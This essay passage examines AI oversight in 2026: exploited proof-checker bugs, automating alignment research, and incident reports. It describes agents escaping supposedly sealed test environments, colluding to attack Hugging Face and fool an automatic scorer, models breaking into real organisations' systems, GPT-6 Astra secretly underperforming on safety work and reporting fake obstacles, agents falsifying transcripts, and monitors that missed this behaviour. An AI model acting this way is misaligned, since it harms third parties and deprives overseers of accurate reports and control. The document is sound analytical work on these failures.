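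Proof checkers make a better case for variety. Separate teams have written kernels for Lean in different programming languages, and a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. This defence failed in July 2026. Lean (2026) announced that a malicious program could make the official kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement. The bug came to light when someone used AI to help produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about whole numbers. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that the false proof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug.

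More bugs turned up within weeks. Release notes from August (Lean, 2026) describe one that OpenAI's internal models helped find. An OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs that exploited it, and nanoda rejected both. Another bug let a false proof past both the official kernel and nanoda. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents a third kernel, written in Lean itself so that people can prove things about it. It probably did not have that bug, but it did have the July one, because its authors had adapted that part of the code from the official kernel.

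A low joint miss rate, like a good result on random tests, is less reassuring when a capable system is searching for the exceptions. With independent checkers, the system still has to find either several bugs or one that the checkers share. For the Riemann proof, the Lean community also used two kernels with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs need checking too, but people are then relying on a few small public programs that anyone can try to break, rather than on the model that wrote the 17 million lines.

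Checkers that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. The test that ran a proved program 105 million times found faults that the proofs could not have found, and the proofs covered inputs that the test would never have reached.

### Handing safety research to AI

Developers already use language models to interpret other models, monitor their written reasoning and audit them. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* places this at the lowest of four levels of automation set out by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. At the highest level, AI would do all safety research, from choosing the questions to running the experiments. People disagree about whether to automate that much.

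Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is hopeful about automating alignment research. In 2023 he helped lead a team at OpenAI that set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, because people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. He does not think anyone is ready to align such systems now, but he considers it "much easier" to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Joe Carlsmith, also at Anthropic, has argued that automating this research will be crucial to preventing catastrophe as AI systems grow more capable.

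Their main argument is that safety research will fall behind if AI does most of the work of making models more capable while people do all the safety research by hand. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says the companies fear being "left in the dust". But he also gives a reason to doubt the safety research AI would do for them. Reinforcement learning rewards results that a grader likes, so a model that points out problems in its own work gets a lower score. Greenblatt says models become a little defensive even when they notice something may be wrong. They may also hold back effort without saying so.

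A model with this habit could pass it on. Transformer compares the process to a game of telephone, in which an instruction to check work carefully becomes an instruction to make the work look carefully checked. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute says that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence of how a model will behave when it is far more capable and works mostly alone. Leike partly agrees, saying the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman yet.

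Leike's aim is circular in the same way as I. J. Good's hope that a docile machine would tell people how to control it. People can avoid this circularity only where they can check the research without trusting the researcher.

They can check some of it in this way. If a model produces a purported proof that a program is safe, people need only read the statement and run several checkers. If it reports a hidden fault in another model, it can include the prompt that triggers the fault, and anyone can try it. People can repeat an experiment with new data, although the model may have chosen an experiment that was bound to succeed. An argument that a training method will still work on a much more capable system has no comparable test, because the system doesn't exist yet. Greenblatt's worry applies most to such arguments, because their grade depends on whether they persuade the reader. A developer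 could therefore delegate proofs and repeatable experiments to models long before it let a model decide whether its successor was safe to build.

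## What did the failures of 2026 show about human control?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers decided beforehand what could go wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported failures that nobody had planned. Some happened during tests of hacking ability, for which companies switch off certain safeguards to see how much a model can do. Another happened during everyday research work, with no test under way.

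### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a collection of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents could reach the internet and one another, although OpenAI's staff had believed each agent was sealed off from both. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

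The agents were trying to cheat. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions, and testing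 resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. By 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with stopping the activity on its systems, though many of the attacking agents had also reached the end of their runs by 12 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own agents were involved only on 20 July, after another alert. They stopped the tests, and by 25 July they had stopped all use of the internal research model behind most of the attack.

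OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' access to outside networks and extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. After a serious alert, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training for two weeks and restarted one large training run only on 28 August, under new safety requirements.

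The new arrangements were soon tested. On 20 September an agent in training that should have been offline reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

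### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although staff at Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, believed they were offline and the models' instructions said they were. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins within a day. The first search missed a set of records, so a fourth break-in, from January, did not come to light until August.

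Each exercise asked a model to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional company's computer, and each time the model broke into a real organisation's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into systems that had nothing to do with their exercises. (A separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing, is not among the four.)

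Nobody at Anthropic stopped any of these attacks, because nobody there knew about them at the time. The package was online for about an hour before the public repository's security system removed it. The research model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that it was attacking a real company, but carried on. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

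In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning treated the real systems as part of it. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence in front of them. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the preceding steps were much more likely to recognise a real system.

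The research model stopped partly by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. A different change worked better on Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It also concedes that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Claude's written reasoning was a plausible explanation of its behaviour, and only an intervention showed that the explanation was poor.

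The same reasoning can mislead a program. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, one that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now uses a program that blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the exercise has a solution and tell the model what it may and may not touch. In a simulated exercise based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while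 the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

### A model that quietly did less

In the third case, which involved no break-in, OpenAI reported on 4 November that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on safety research without telling anyone. The model sometimes quietly did only part of a task, which could lead researchers to think the work was proceeding normally. It also abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* dates the discovery to 20 August. A researcher using Astra to study how models sabotage work had made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment.

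To measure the effect, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. One task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it didn't. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

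OpenAI then removed various runs from the comparison to see which ones accounted for the difference:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that looked only for refusals and stated decisions would therefore have missed more than three quarters of the gap. One that flagged every ethical doubt would miss less of it, but would also flag a lot of ordinary work. When employees used Astra day to day, its reasoning included such doubts in 7.9% of safety-related tasks, and included a decision to secretly withhold help in only 0.25% of requests about safety and alignment.

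A difference of this size is also hard for one person to notice. If each checklist item were an independent trial, a researcher would need about 490 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 16% with a standard statistical test. The researchers who noticed it had seen more extreme cases, in which a project stopped making progress.

No specific measure stopped the behaviour, although researchers could avoid it by using another model. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one program that graded answers during training rated quietly withholding help more favourably than refusing or doing the work in full, but OpenAI could not establish that this was the cause. OpenAI is developing new tests and monitors for the behaviour and plans to adjust the training of later models.

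OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, since many of these tasks involve work such as teaching a model to evade monitors. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted by thezvi, objects that an aligned model would tell the user that it did not want to help. Both may be right, because concealment can do harm even when the motive is harmless. A company that relied on such a model for automated safety research could conclude that a promising method does not work when the model had barely tried it.

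### Failures of configuration

A faulty configuration is the easiest of these problems to correct, because people can cut a test environment off from the internet without understanding the model being tested. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Setting impossible exercises was the same kind of mistake, and checking beforehand that each exercise can be solved would remove much of the incentive to cheat.

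But a configuration that contains one model may not contain the next. OpenAI designed its environment to be closed, but the agents found weaknesses that the company's engineers didn't know about. The repairs in early July kept the agents off the internet for about two days. People may correct every weakness they learn of and still fall behind if agents find new ones faster, the timing problem that worried Wiener.

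### Failures of detection

Control also depends on noticing a problem while there is still time to act. The table shows how long the developer took to recognise each failure, including the OpenAI training run in September.

| Failure | Began | Developer recognised it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | A security alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
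| Anthropic's earliest incident | January | August | A further check of old records |
| Anthropic's other three | April or later | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Astra's underperformance | Not known | 20 August | Researchers whose work had stalled |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | 15 minutes later | An automatic monitor |

At OpenAI in June, the program had worked, but people misjudged its warning, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. Anthropic similarly found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Someone who sees many false alarms has good reason to expect another, so training people better may not help much. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a run no longer continues when people are unsure about an alert, though this will interrupt some harmless work.

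People could not have searched the records without programs. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on one of the two models that had taken part in it. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used agents running that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The attacking agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples the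 investigators found were small tests. The investigators checked what they could by hand and still consider the inquiry less reliable than one that people could have carried out themselves.

### Failures of the model's own aims

Sealed environments and fast alarms limit a model's actions without changing what it tries to do. OpenAI found that some training tasks had rewarded the research model for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that it did this more often as training went on. To test whether such rewards could cause more serious misbehaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training behaved far less badly. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce recklessness, although Anthropic doesn't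 think it is the only cause of its incidents.

Neither company found a model pursuing a private goal unrelated to its work. Most of the behaviour resembles Wiener's bottle factory, where the machine pursues the target it was given and the owner finds out too late what the target left out. The comparison fits less well for some agents in the Hugging Face attack, which ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercises because the results would help the others. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks they extended the habit to settings where nobody wanted it.

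Faulty aims are a failure of steering, and they can affect a model's behaviour even in settings where there is nothing to contain. A better-sealed environment would have made no difference to Astra, because it was working where OpenAI had put it. Aims also matter more as models get better at evading the other defences. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, partly because no test had combined mixed evidence about whether the model's situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

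### A warning or a contained accident?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that loss of control is a near-term risk. Of the year's failures, the attack on Hugging Face most supports that view. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the attack a warning shot and reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* quotes OpenAI's own statement that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

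Others see an accident that ordinary precautions could have prevented. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, that the episode was mainly about containment and that the security practices of the past three decades still determine the outcome. People who take this view can also point to what happened afterwards. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI's tests used an incident the company had already studied, and the next one may be different.

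People contained these incidents, disclosed them and repaired much of the damage, but with some qualifications. Hugging Face itself contained the incident on its own systems, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not know they had been broken into. The companies chose what to disclose. OpenAI set the scope of the outside inquiry and could remove non-public information from the findings, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. The repairs covered the known weaknesses in software and monitoring, but the cause of Astra's behaviour is still unknown.

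OpenAI's staff shut down the agents and then the model once they understood what was happening, so these cases do not show that people had lost the ability to stop a system. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. But people did lose the ability to predict the systems' behaviour, and therefore the chance to correct them before they did harm. The argument that worse is coming soon therefore depends on a forecast that more capable models will do more damage before anyone notices, or will hide it better. Astra gives some support to the second possibility, because its predecessor showed no such gap and the monitors missed Astra's.

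American lawmakers first addressed how to stop AI systems. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. This could have shortened September's two-and-a-half-hour delay, if the delay was technical. It would have made less difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and decided that the run could continue.
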